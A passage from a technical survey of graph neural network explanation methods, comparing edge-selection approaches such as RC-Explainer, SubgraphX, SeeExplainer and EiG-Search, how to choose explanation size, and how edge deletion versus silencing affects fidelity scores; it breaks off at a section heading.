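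Training does not remove the difficulty with AND pairs either, because the paper's training objective weights each choice by the reward of that step alone. The first edge of an AND pair therefore gets no credit for making the second one useful. A policy that maximised the sum of the conditional scores over all steps could learn to accept a first edge that is useless on its own, because that sum depends only on the final set of edges.

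Wang and colleagues compared RC-Explainer with six other explainers in 2022. They measured the same area under the accuracy curve used for ReFine, and how often the GNN reproduced its prediction from only the top 10% of edges. The graphs in REDDIT-MULTI-5K represent online discussions, and those in Visual Genome describe the objects in photographs. The table gives the best competitor in each case. CXPlain learns to predict the effect of deletion, PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to random perturbations, and Grad-CAM weights node representations by gradients.

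| Dataset | Measure | Best other method | RC-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | Top 10% | 0.868 (CXPlain) | 0.986 |
| Mutagenicity | Area | 0.899 (PGExplainer) | 0.964 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Top 10% | 0.300 (PGM-Explainer) | 0.472 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Area | 0.439 (CXPlain) | 0.521 |
| Visual Genome | Top 10% | 0.894 (Grad-CAM) | 0.976 |
| Visual Genome | Area | 0.917 (Grad-CAM) | 0.901 |

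On Visual Genome, RC-Explainer only matched Grad-CAM overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that an object's appearance may be more informative about the scene than its relations to other objects. Accuracy also dropped steeply between the top 10% and the top 20% of edges, and they attribute this drop to subgraphs unlike the GNN's training data.

The gains at 10% are large, but the reward trains RC-Explainer for the very thing the test measures. The comparison also lacks the untrained greedy search, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from conditional selection and how much from training on the target. Explaining a molecule took 0.68 seconds, against 2.57 for GNNExplainer and 0.01 for Grad-CAM. On the Reddit graphs, which average 595 edges, it took 23.8 seconds, against 2.14 for GNNExplainer. These times exclude training. (The "RCExplainer" in some benchmarks, including that of Lu and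 colleagues, is a different method.)

RC-Explainer can choose any remaining edge, so the selected subgraph may be disconnected. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also adds one edge at a time but requires each new edge to connect to those already selected. It scores a candidate by the positive and negative interactions among groups of edges in the enlarged subgraph. It estimates these interactions by sampling to reduce computation.

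### Searching for a connected subgraph

SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), scores whole subgraphs instead of individual edges. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, together with its edges. If the graph breaks apart, it keeps only the largest piece. The possible removals form a tree that is far too large to search completely.

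Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, decides which branches to follow. At each step it picks the removal with the highest value of

Q + λR · √(total visits)/(1 + visits to this branch).

Q is the average score of the subgraphs that earlier passes reached through this branch, and R is the score of the subgraph right after the removal. The second term favours branches with few visits, so the search tries new removals early and later concentrates on those that have led to high scores. After 20 passes, SubgraphX returns the best small subgraph it has reached.

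The score R is a Shapley value in which the whole subgraph counts as one player and every other node is a separate player. SubgraphX draws 100 random sets of nodes, using only those close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph, and averages how much the GNN's output rises when the subgraph is added to each set. Nodes left out keep their edges but have their features set to zero.

Counting a pair as one player solves part of the AND problem, since the pair gets the full score of 1 without either edge having to be useful alone. It still does not separate AND from OR, because in both cases the pair scores 1 and each single edge scores 1/2. In the four-edge model, the same score gives the set {a, c, d} 1.7 and {a, b, c} only 1.6, although keeping {a, b, c} gives the higher output. This happens because removing a, c and d leaves nothing that works, and the Shapley value reflects necessity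 as well as sufficiency. Scoring edges jointly is therefore not enough to determine the best set, which also depends on the purpose of the explanation.

SubgraphX outputs a set of nodes with one score for the whole set, not a ranking of edges. The best five-node subgraph may not contain the best four-node one, so there is no list to cut off at different values of K. The explanation also includes every edge between the selected nodes. Lu and colleagues point out that if three nodes form a triangle, selecting them always includes all three edges, even when the GNN used only two. They also note that a single connected subgraph can't represent two separate nitro groups without including the atoms between them.

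Yuan and colleagues compared computing requirements on 50 molecules, averaging 25 atoms each, from BBBP, a dataset that records whether compounds cross the blood–brain barrier.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 for training | 0.18 |

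SubgraphX's Fid+ is about three times that of the other two explainers, which makes it roughly 200% higher, rather than 300% as reported. At similar sparsity, SubgraphX led in five of six experiments and came slightly behind PGExplainer on BA-Shapes. Running time varies greatly with the graphs and settings. Lu and colleagues measured an average of 419.8 seconds on Mutagenicity with a standard deviation of 655.5, so some molecules must have taken far longer than the average.

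Much of this time goes into scoring each candidate subgraph from scratch. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2022) shows how to compute a different joint score quickly. The method scores a subgraph by adding up the contributions of all paths through the GNN's layers that stay inside it. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but one backward pass sums their contributions layer by layer. The method requires access to the GNN's internals and doesn't propose the subgraphs itself.

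*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces MAGE, which computes the interactions between all pairs of nodes once and then searches for the groups with the largest totals. MAGE can return several separate groups, including ones that lower the prediction. The paper reports explanation accuracy up to 27.55% higher than the best competitor's. To avoid running the GNN on disconnected graphs, MAGE scores a disconnected set as the sum of its pieces' scores. Two separate nitro groups that are each sufficient for the prediction then count as 2 instead of 1, so the score doesn't reflect their redundancy unless other atoms in the set connect them.

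Two other methods greatly reduce the number of GNN runs needed for ordinary Shapley values. For a molecule with 30 atoms, computing exact values and interactions directly would take 2³⁰, or about a billion, runs. Muschalik and colleagues need only 7,693, because a node's representation depends only on the nodes whose messages reach it. Their method requires a GNN that ends with linear pooling and a linear output layer. Heidari and Rabusseau fit a compact model to the GNN's output with as few as 50 runs, and the compact model's Shapley values have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. The experiments in both papers score nodes rather than edges.

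*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025) uses GNNShap to estimate the Shapley value of each edge. Removing the 80% of edges with the lowest average values from the citation network Cora lowered accuracy by less than 2%. This is encouraging, but Shapley values that take less compute to estimate still give each of two edges 1/2, whether the prediction needs both edges (AND) or either one (OR).

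### SeeExplainer and deleting groups of edges

SeeExplainer deletes groups of neighbouring edges together. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, published the method in July 2026. A "granular ball" is a group of nodes with the edges between them. SeeExplainer works in four steps:

- It takes the √n nodes with the most neighbours as centres, where n is the number of nodes, and assigns every other node to a centre by spreading outwards along the edges.
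- It tries to split each group around its two best-connected nodes. If Q is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, it accepts the split when the two parts' values of Q add up to more than the Q of the whole group, and then repeats the step on the parts.
- It deletes each group as a whole, and each edge between groups separately, and measures how far the output falls.
- It keeps every group and edge whose fall exceeds the average fall from deleting a single edge of the graph.

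Deleting a group of edges at once reveals redundancy inside the group. If a group contains two edges and either one is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes the output by 0, while deleting both changes it by 1. But if two nitro groups are each sufficient and belong to different granular balls, deleting either ball alone still changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues motivate the method with a nitro group that contributes more than the sum of its bonds, which they call synergy. But when one measures contributions by deleting edges, this pattern indicates redundancy. If either of two edges is enough (OR), deleting both lowers the output by 1, while the drops from deleting each alone add up to 0. If both edges are needed (AND), deleting both still lowers the output by 1, but the drops from deleting each alone add up to 2.

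The threshold does not test for synergy either. In the toy network from the first section, the edges contribute +3, +1, −1 and −2 without interacting, so deleting a single edge lowers the logit by 0.25 on average. Deleting the +3 and −2 edges together lowers it by 1, so that group passes even though its edges don't interact. A test for synergy would compare the drop from deleting the whole group with the sum of the drops from deleting each of its edges alone.

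The grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, so it can split a unit that the GNN treats as a whole. For example, a ring of six atoms has a Q of 1, but its two halves of three atoms each have a total Q of 1.33, so the rule splits the ring. SeeExplainer may still select both halves and the bonds between them, but it no longer tests the ring as one group.

The reported results are nevertheless strong. Chen and colleagues tested the explainers on ten datasets with two types of GNN, scoring each explainer by Fid+ minus Fid-, in percentage points. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 comparisons. The table shows the results for five of the datasets with a GIN.

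| Dataset | GNNExplainer | EiG-Search | SeeExplainer | SeeExplainer without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.1 | 13.4 | 64.2 | 11.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 5.5 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 47.1 |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 4.4 | 41.9 | 69.8 | 37.4 |
| ENZYMES (enzyme function) | 10.2 | 26.6 | 69.2 | 21.2 |
| DD (protein structure) | 29.5 | 72.1 | 95.7 | 40.4 |

The explanations behind these scores differ in size. The other methods' scores are averages over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.9, including those of EiG-Search, which normally chooses a size for each graph. SeeExplainer returns the same subgraph at every sparsity level, and the table does not give its size. Size matters because Fid+ minus Fid- does not penalize larger explanations. Returning the entire graph gives a Fid- of 0 and a Fid+ equal to the whole difference between the full and the empty graph.

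The last column has the same problem, since leaving out the groups also makes the explanation smaller. Comparing SeeExplainer with random groups of the same sizes would show whether its way of grouping edges helps.

SeeExplainer also measures the output for the true class, not the predicted one. On ENZYMES, the GIN classified only about 40% of graphs correctly, so for most graphs the explanation concerns a class the GIN did not predict.

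### What joint selection costs

Greedy search can also run backwards, starting with all edges and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal lowers the output least. In the four-edge model, this finds a best set at every size, because removing either edge of the intact AND pair loses the pair's full value. Backward search fails when K is too small for the pair. If an AND pair is worth 1.5 and two independent edges are worth 1 each, the search drops the independent edges first. At K = 1, it keeps only one edge of the pair, which contributes nothing alone.

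The table compares the options for selecting 5 edges from a molecule with 30.

| Method | Runs of the GNN | Gain over a plain sort |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K by deletion | 31 | None |
| Deletion of every edge and every pair | 466 | Measures both kinds of interaction between two edges |
| Greedy addition | 140 | Avoids duplicates but can miss AND pairs |
| Backward elimination | 450 | Keeps AND pairs if K leaves room for them |
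| RC-Explainer | 1, after training | Approximates greedy addition |
| SubgraphX | Up to 2,400 per search step | Scores connected subgraphs as a whole |
| SeeExplainer | 31, plus 1 per group | Finds redundancy within a group |

The figure for SubgraphX comes from its default of 12 candidate removals per step, with two runs for each of 100 samples. Chen and colleagues calculate that SeeExplainer's running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph. Their calculation includes the grouping but not the GNN runs for deleting each edge once.

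On molecules, a forward or backward greedy search is fast enough to use directly, and it needs no training. RC-Explainer makes sense for explaining the same GNN's predictions on many medium-sized graphs. SubgraphX's computation time is hard to justify unless the explanation has to be one connected piece, and Akkas considers it usable only on small graphs. SeeExplainer takes little more computation than plain deletion, but its advantage at equal size is unproven.

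Someone who already has deletion scores can check whether any of this is necessary by deleting the K selected edges together, which takes one more run. If the output falls by about the sum of their scores, a plain sort is probably adequate for those edges. A larger fall means that some of the edges can substitute for each other, and a smaller one means that some depend on each other. But the two effects can cancel out. In the four-edge model, deleting all the edges lowers the output by 2.2, close to the single-deletion total of 2, even though the model consists entirely of interactions.

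## Deciding how many edges to keep

To turn a ranking of edges into an explanation, someone has to decide how many edges to keep. A short list is easy to read but may leave out something the GNN relied on, while a long list is harder to use. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built from power grid data, holds that there is no such thing as a good explanation size. Still, some sizes suit a particular question better than others.

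### What happens as K grows

In the toy network from the first section, the four edges contribute +3, +1, −1 and −2 to the logit. The table shows the probability of the class when the GNN receives only the K edges with the highest signed scores, and when it receives only the remaining edges.

| K | Edge added | Probability with only the top K | Probability without the top K | Fid+ minus Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
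| 1 | +3 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.833 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.982 | 0.047 | 0.935 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.833 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

One edge is enough to keep the predicted class, but the probability returns to its original value of 0.731 only at K = 4, when every edge is kept. As K increases, the probability rises and then falls, because the ranking adds all the evidence for the class before any of the evidence against it. Adding the second edge therefore moves the probability further from the original. The curve depends on the ranking. With the absolute ranking, the probability already matches the original at K = 2.

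### Six rules for choosing the size

The table compares six rules on the toy network, where the GNN predicts the class as long as its probability is at least 0.5.

| Rule | Question it answers | Edges selected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed K (here 3) | Which K edges have the highest scores? | +3, +1, −1 |
| Fixed share (here half) | Which edges rank highest, relative to the size of the graph? | +3, +1 |
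| Score threshold (here above 0) | Which edges count towards the class individually? | +3, +1 |
| Smallest set that keeps the class | How little does the GNN need to give the same answer? | +3 or +1 |
| Smallest set whose removal flips the class | What would have to go for the answer to change? | +3 |
| Highest Fid+ minus Fid- | Which edges best combine sufficiency and necessity? | +3, +1 |

A fixed K suits a reader who can inspect only a limited number of edges. *PowerGraph* chooses top-K selection because, unlike a fixed share or a threshold, it limits the number of edges regardless of graph size. However, its formula keeps the top k percent of edges, so the number kept grows with the graph. At a sparsity of 0.8, a fixed share keeps 6 edges of a molecule with 30 bonds but 119 edges of a Reddit discussion with 595.

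Lu and colleagues object to using the same K, or the same share of edges, for every graph in a dataset. They give the example of nitrobenzene, which has one nitro group, and p-dinitrobenzene, which has two. If hydrogen atoms are left out, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds make up 2 of the 9 bonds in nitrobenzene and 4 of the 12 in p-dinitrobenzene, so neither a fixed K nor a fixed share selects exactly these bonds in both molecules.

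The right K also depends on whether the goal is to find edges that preserve the prediction when kept or edges that change it when deleted. For a GNN that detects whether a molecule has at least one complete nitro group, keeping the two N–O bonds of one group preserves the class in both nitrobenzene and p-dinitrobenzene. Changing the class takes one deletion in nitrobenzene and two in p-dinitrobenzene, one from each group.

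A score threshold lets the explanation's size vary from graph to graph, and a threshold of 0 has a clear meaning for signed scores. It means less for a learned mask, whose weights depend on the size penalty. *Zorro* (2021) tried three ways of turning soft masks into hard ones, and all three produced dense explanations. One rescaled the weights to between 0 and 1 and kept everything above 0.01, and its explanations varied more in size. *Zorro* warns that these size differences can bias a comparison between explainers.

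### When the answer sets K

The early papers avoided the problem by using prior knowledge. Ying and colleagues set the size limit to that of the planted motif on synthetic data and to 10 on real data, though they describe it as a limit on nodes in one sentence and on edges in the next. Luo and colleagues did the same for their drawings, setting K to the number of motif edges, or to 10 for molecules. This choice doesn't affect their AUC scores, but it makes the drawings look better. If an explainer ranks the six edges of a house first, the drawing shows only the house at K = 6 but includes four irrelevant edges at K = 10.

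Someone studying real data doesn't know the pattern's size in advance, and may not know whether there is a pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes setting the explanation's size to the motif's size as leaking the answer into the evaluation. Even with the size set this way, the explanation may not be enough to reproduce the GNN's prediction. In one test with the size set to 6, the GNN predicted a different class in 66% of cases when given only the explanatory subgraph.

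The paper recommends checking every final subgraph for such a flip, which takes one run of the GNN. It also recommends choosing the subgraph size by a grid search on a test set, which removes the leak but still uses the same size for every graph.

### Comparing explainers over a range of sizes

Which of two explainers does better can depend on K. In the four-edge model from the previous section, edges a and b add 1 to the output only if both are present, and either c or d is enough to add 1.2. Deletion scores rank a and b first, and Shapley values rank c and d first. At K = 2, the edges kept by deletion scores add 1 and those kept by Shapley values add 1.2, but at K = 3 the totals are 2.2 and 1.2.

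| K | Output with the top K by deletion | Output with the top K by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Shapley values do better than deletion at K = 2 but worse at K = 3. Averaging over several values of K helps, but which method comes out ahead still depends on the range. From K = 1 to 3, the averages are 1.07 for deletion and 1.20 for Shapley values. From K = 2 to 4, they are 1.80 and 1.53.

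The same thing happens with real explainers. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) compares GNNs that produce their own explanations at sparsities from 0.50 to 0.75. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB had a lower Fid- than the paper's own method, GraphOracle, but only at the higher sparsities. On BACE, a set of drug-like molecules, the average fidelity score of a third method fell from 4.28% to −3.03% when sparsity rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Whether that method's explanations look good could therefore depend on which of these two sparsities a paper reports.

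Plotting the whole curve is therefore better. The curve for keeping edges shows the smallest K that preserves the class, the K at which the curve levels off, and any stretch where the output exceeds its original value. The main feature of the curve for removing edges is the K at which the class flips. A curve for randomly ordered edges shows how much of these effects is due to the number of edges alone.

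The random curve matters because a large explanation can score well whatever it contains. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) found that random selection had about the same fidelity as GNNExplainer on graphs where neighbours often share a class. On the citation network Cora, fidelity alone would favour GNNExplainer, which scored slightly higher than the paper's own method, but its explanations averaged 18 nodes, compared with 2 for the paper's method.

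Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. Di Mauro and colleagues use the area under the removal curve from 0 to 50% of the edges, in steps of 10%. Chen and colleagues average fidelity over several sparsities and also report how far the fidelity at each sparsity departs from that average. They treat a small departure as a sign of stability. But an explainer that returned the same subgraph at every sparsity would always have a departure of 0. A steady curve is not necessarily good, since leaving out more edges should eventually change the output.

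Nerini and colleagues instead count how many edges one has to remove, in ranked order, before the class flips. They call this number Effective Compactness:

EC = min({i ≥ 1 : removing the top i edges flips the class} ∪ {100, M}),

where M is the number of edges in the computation graph. In the toy network, EC is 1. This is easy to interpret, but if no removal flips the class, the formula returns M or 100, whichever is smaller. A node with three edges whose prediction rests entirely on its own features therefore gets an EC of 3, which looks excellent. One should report such cases separately.

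### EiG-Search: trying every size

Lu and colleagues choose the number of edges, K, separately for each graph. Their method, EiG-Search, scores every edge by deletion and sorts the edges by score. For each K, it treats the top K edges as a candidate explanation, and it returns the candidate with the highest Fid+ minus Fid-. In the text, K runs from 1 to M, but in the pseudocode it runs from 2 to M − 1, so the pseudocode can never return a single edge.

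For a molecule with 30 bonds, scoring the edges takes 31 runs of the GNN and the search takes 56, two for each of 28 sizes, for a total of 87. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of edges, and Lu and colleagues describe the method as linear time, but each run also takes longer on a larger graph.

Lu and colleagues explain why the search does not always favour the largest explanation. Suppose nitro groups are evidence for class a and carbon rings are evidence for class b. Removing the nitro groups lowers the probability of class a, but also removing ring bonds weakens the evidence for class b, so the probability of class a may rise again. In the toy network, the score peaks at K = 2 for the same reason.

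Writing out the combined score shows what it rewards:

Fid+ − Fid- = [p(E) − p(E \ S)] − [p(E) − p(S)] = p(S) − p(E \ S).

The original probability p(E) cancels out, so the search favors a subgraph for which the GNN gives the class a high probability, while the remaining edges do not. In the toy network it chooses K = 2, where the probability of 0.982 is further from the original 0.731 than at any other size. The search is therefore reasonable for finding evidence for a class, but not for reproducing the GNN's output.

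The search also depends on the ranking. It considers only about M of the 2^M possible subgraphs, so it finds the best cut-off rather than the best subgraph. In Lu and colleagues' example, p-dinitrobenzene, every deletion score is 0 if either nitro group is enough for the prediction, and trying every K cannot fix the ranking. A real GNN's output usually changes a little with each deletion, which may be enough to rank the nitro bonds first.

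Adding the search to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient methods improved their scores on all three datasets tested. Some improvement was inevitable, because the search maximises the score used in the test, and picking the best K for each graph can't do worse on average than using one K from the same range. But EiG-Search still came first when the other methods used the same search, which suggests that its ranking was better too.

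### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the class

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the graph that makes the GNN predict a different class. If the change consists only of deletions, the deleted edges are an explanatory subgraph chosen for necessity. *GNNX-BENCH* points out that counterfactual explainers determine the size of the explanation themselves, whereas other explainers require the user to set it.

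De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, propose a counterfactual method called XPlore. It minimises

L = L_pred + β · (size of the edge changes + size of the feature changes).

XPlore stores a number for every pair of nodes and treats the pair as joined when its number is at least 0. In each iteration, it builds the graph, runs the GNN and updates the numbers by one gradient step. While the predicted class is unchanged, the loss term L_pred pushes the output away from the original prediction. Once the class changes, L_pred is 0 and only the term weighted by β remains, which pulls the graph back towards the original. XPlore saves the graph closest to the original that it has found with a different class. A higher β favours fewer edits but does not set their number, so it is a less direct control than K.

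XPlore can also add edges and change node features. De Sanctis and colleagues measured how often each kind of change found a different class.

| Allowed changes | MUTAG | BBBP |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting edges (CF-GNNExplainer, an earlier method) | 10.1% | 22.3% |
| Deleting and adding edges | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| Deleting and adding edges, changing features | 67.6% | 79.8% |

An added edge cannot be part of an explanatory subgraph, because the GNN never received it. The first row is therefore the relevant one for selecting existing edges, and it suggests that the rule "find the smallest set whose removal flips the class" often has no answer. In some of the failures, CF-GNNExplainer may have missed a set that works, since it does not try every set.

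XPlore's changes are not always small either, and De Sanctis and colleagues report generally high edit distances. This may be partly because missing edges start at 0 plus random noise, so by the published formula about half of them are present in the first graph. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds, that would add about 200 bonds, which the β term then has to remove.

### Why the smallest sufficient set can mislead

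Keeping the fewest edges that preserve the predicted class seems to be the most sparing rule. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call the result a trivial explanation in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. A subgraph R of G is a trivial explanation of the prediction g(G) if g(R) = g(G) and no smaller subgraph gives the same prediction.

Two different classifiers can provably have the same trivial explanations on every graph where their outputs match. Suppose one classifier checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and the other checks whether it has no isolated node. Both output yes on a triangle. They also output yes on any single edge with its two end nodes, so that subgraph is a trivial explanation for both. When both output no, any single node is a trivial explanation for both. Pooling the explanations of many such graphs doesn't distinguish the classifiers, because the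 two collections are identical.

This example works because the explanation drops the third node of the triangle. Explainers that only remove edges would leave that node isolated, and the smallest sufficient sets would then differ. But the same problem can still arise with these explainers. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones, as in the GraphMask experiment, and another might check whether it has at least one black edge. Whenever both output yes, the smallest sufficient set for either is a single black edge, even if all the nodes stay in the graph.

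Azzolin and colleagues compare trivial explanations with a stronger kind, the prime implicant explanation. A subgraph R qualifies if

- every graph between R and G, including R and G themselves, gets the same prediction as G;
- no smaller part of R has this property.

The prediction must therefore stay the same no matter how many of the omitted edges one puts back. On the triangle, the two classifiers now have different explanations. One edge is still enough for "has an edge", but "has no isolated node" needs two edges that together reach all three nodes. With only one edge, adding the third node without its edges changes the answer.

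The toy network shows the same gain. The +3 edge and the +1 edge each keep the class on their own, so both are trivial explanations. Adding the −2 edge to the +1 edge lowers the probability to 0.269, so the +1 edge is not a prime implicant explanation. The +3 edge is a prime implicant explanation because adding both negative edges lowers the probability only to 0.5, which is just enough to keep the class.

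Prime implicant explanations can be large, because a set of edges that reaches every node of an n-node graph has at least n/2 edges. They are also very hard to find or even to check. Checking a 5-edge explanation in a 30-edge graph means testing every combination of the other 25 edges, about 34 million graphs. At a thousandth of a second each, that takes more than nine hours for one candidate. Testing a random sample of these graphs is fast and can expose a bad explanation, but it can't prove that an explanation qualifies.

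A prime implicant explanation also doesn't have to be necessary for the prediction. In p-dinitrobenzene, each of the two nitro groups is a prime implicant explanation, and deleting just one of them leaves the prediction unchanged. Flipping the class requires deleting at least one edge from every prime implicant explanation, because any that stays intact preserves the prediction.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a GNN's rule is "the graph contains this pattern", trivial and prime implicant explanations are the same for graphs that contain the pattern. The smallest sufficient set is a good target for such rules but a poor one for rules about counts, majorities or whole graphs. Someone explaining an unfamiliar GNN usually doesn't know which kind of rule it follows.

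Azzolin and colleagues study self-explaining networks, but their comparison of the two kinds of explanation applies to any graph classifier, so it also covers a post-hoc explainer that stops at the smallest set preserving the class. Their separate theorem that training leads self-explaining networks to trivial explanations does not apply as broadly, because it assumes perfect accuracy, hard masks and particular training losses. Azzolin and colleagues expect their findings to extend to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, since both look for small sufficient subgraphs. This is plausible but unproven, and the top K edges of a soft mask need not be the smallest sufficient set.

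### Details that change the selected edges

Two programs that use the same scores, selection rule and K can still return different subgraphs, for example because they break ties differently. In the toy network, the +1 and −1 edges tie for third place when ranked by absolute score. At K = 3, the probability is 0.881 if the software picks the +1 edge and 0.5 if it picks the −1 edge. Di Mauro and colleagues break ties by the order in which the software stores the edges, which is reproducible but arbitrary, so they also repeat the analysis with random tie-breaking. Returning all tied edges avoids the arbitrary choice but can return more than K edges.

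K can count either undirected edges or the arcs that represent them. Each edge has two arcs, so the top ten arcs can belong to five to ten edges. Adding the two arcs' scores and ranking whole edges removes this ambiguity, but it also changes fidelity results.

Requiring the explanation to be connected can change it even more. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the explanation should be a single chemical group. In p-dinitrobenzene, this would discard one of the two nitro groups. Joining the groups instead would add both carbon–nitrogen bonds and three ring bonds, so the explanation would grow from 4 bonds to 9 of the molecule's 12. Requiring a connection makes more sense for node classification, where messages have to reach the node being explained.

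The PGExplainer code in Dive into Graphs takes the (K + 1)-th highest score as a threshold and keeps only the arcs that score strictly higher. If the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 and K is 2, the threshold is 0.7 and only one arc remains. If K is at least the number of arcs, the code still leaves out the lowest-scoring one.

Ties are unavoidable on undirected graphs because the library gives both arcs of an edge their average score. An odd K puts the threshold between the two arcs of a pair, and the code drops both. K = 5 returns two undirected edges, and K = 1 returns none. The default of K = 10 returns five edges if there are no other ties.

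The code then converts the selected arcs into a list of their end nodes. To test the explanation, it sets the features of those nodes to zero and runs the GNN again. The test therefore covers every edge between two listed nodes, including edges the ranking left out. For example, if the ranking selects five bonds of a six-atom ring, the list contains all six atoms, so the test also covers the sixth bond.

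The library computes sparsity from nodes too. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds, five bonds in a row touch 6 atoms and give a sparsity of 0.80, while five separate bonds touch 10 atoms and give 0.67. The sparsity counted in edges is 0.83 in both cases.

The library's drawing function instead doubles K for undirected graphs and keeps edges whose scores equal the threshold, so ties add edges rather than remove them. With K = 10, the drawing shows at least ten undirected edges, while the reported score is based on the end nodes of five.

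## What removing an edge does to the fidelity score

To compute a fidelity score, we remove edges and run the GNN again. We can remove an edge in two ways. Deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the GNN then recomputes everything that depends on the list of edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Silencing sets the edge's message to zero and leaves everything else as it was. The toy network from the first section gives the same output either way, but many GNNs do not, so the same explanation can have two different fidelity scores.

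### A node that averages its messages

Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 0 from its three neighbours, which gives 3. Deleting the edge that carries 6 leaves two messages, 3 and 0, with an average of 1.5. Silencing that edge instead replaces the 6 with 0, so the node still averages three messages and gets 1. The table shows both results for each edge.

| Message on the edge | Average after deletion | Fall | Average after silencing | Fall |
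|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 |

If n messages have an average of m̄, deleting the edge with message m lowers the average by (m − m̄)/(n − 1), while silencing the edge, which sets its message to zero, lowers the average by m/n. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how far the message is from the average. With messages of 6, 3 and 0, deleting the edge that carries 3 has no effect because its message equals the average. Deleting the edge that carries 0 raises the average, although silencing it has no effect. If the edges are ranked by absolute effect and the top two are kept, deletion selects the edges that carry 6 and 0, and silencing selects those that carry 6 and 3.

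Signed rankings can also differ when the graph has more than one such node. Suppose a second node averages messages of 6 and 4, and the GNN adds the two nodes' results. Removing the second node's stronger edge lowers the output by 1 under deletion and by 3 under silencing. For the first node's stronger edge, the drops are 1.5 and 2, so that edge ranks highest under deletion, while the second node's ranks highest under silencing.

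Setting an edge's weight to zero has the same effect on a sum as removing the edge, but not on a mean, because the edge still counts in the denominator. This is easy to overlook. When a user asks about the denominator in *Question about GNNExplainer*, a thread on the DGL library's forum, the reply confirms that zero-weight edges are counted but adds that the zeros "make no difference".

### When the two operations agree

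Di Mauro and colleagues work out when the choice doesn't matter. They write a GNN layer as

h′(v) = UPDATE(h(v), AGG{c(u→v) · m(u→v)}),

where the coefficient c(u→v) scales the message and may depend on the other edges in the graph. Let U be the set of removed edges. Deletion and silencing give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

- adding zero messages never changes the aggregate, so AGG{m₁, …, mₙ, 0} = AGG{m₁, …, mₙ};
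- removing edges never changes the coefficients of the edges that remain, so c(u→v) is the same for E \ U as for E.

The final output must also depend only on the nodes' final representations. The result then holds for every graph, every set U and all values of the GNN's parameters.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start from the same node features, so the remaining edges carry the same messages in the first layer. The second condition gives these messages the same coefficients, and the first ensures that the zeros on the silenced edges have no effect. Every node therefore gets the same new representation in both runs, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

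A GIN adds up its messages with a coefficient of 1, so it meets both conditions. Mean aggregation fails the first one, as the example showed. A GCN fails the second because its coefficient is

c(u→v) = 1/√(d(u) · d(v)),

where d counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself. If v has three neighbours with no other connections, each coefficient is 1/√(2 · 4) = 0.354. Deleting one of the edges raises the other two coefficients to 1/√(2 · 3) = 0.408, so the remaining messages arrive 15% stronger. Silencing leaves them at 0.354.

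GATv2, a later version of GAT, also fails the second condition, because the attention weights at a node always add up to 1. If three edges have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas silencing it leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

When a layer adds up its messages, the first-layer difference between deletion and silencing at node v is

Δ(v) = Σ [c(u→v) after deletion − c(u→v) before] · m(u→v),

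where the sum runs over the edges that remain. The removed edges contribute nothing in either case, so the whole difference comes from edges that nobody removed. It need not grow with the change in the coefficients, since the remaining messages can cancel. If the coefficients of the messages 1 and −1 both rise by 2, Δ(v) is 0.

To confirm that the operations can give different results, Di Mauro and colleagues took untrained GNNs and tried every possible set of removed edges on a small irregular graph. The table gives the largest difference in the logit. The two versions of GraphSAGE, another common architecture, share the same weights and differ only in how they combine messages.

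| GNN | Zeros have no effect | Coefficients stay fixed | Largest difference in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

These are worst cases with random parameters, so they do not indicate how large the difference usually is in a trained GNN.

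### Which operation the software uses

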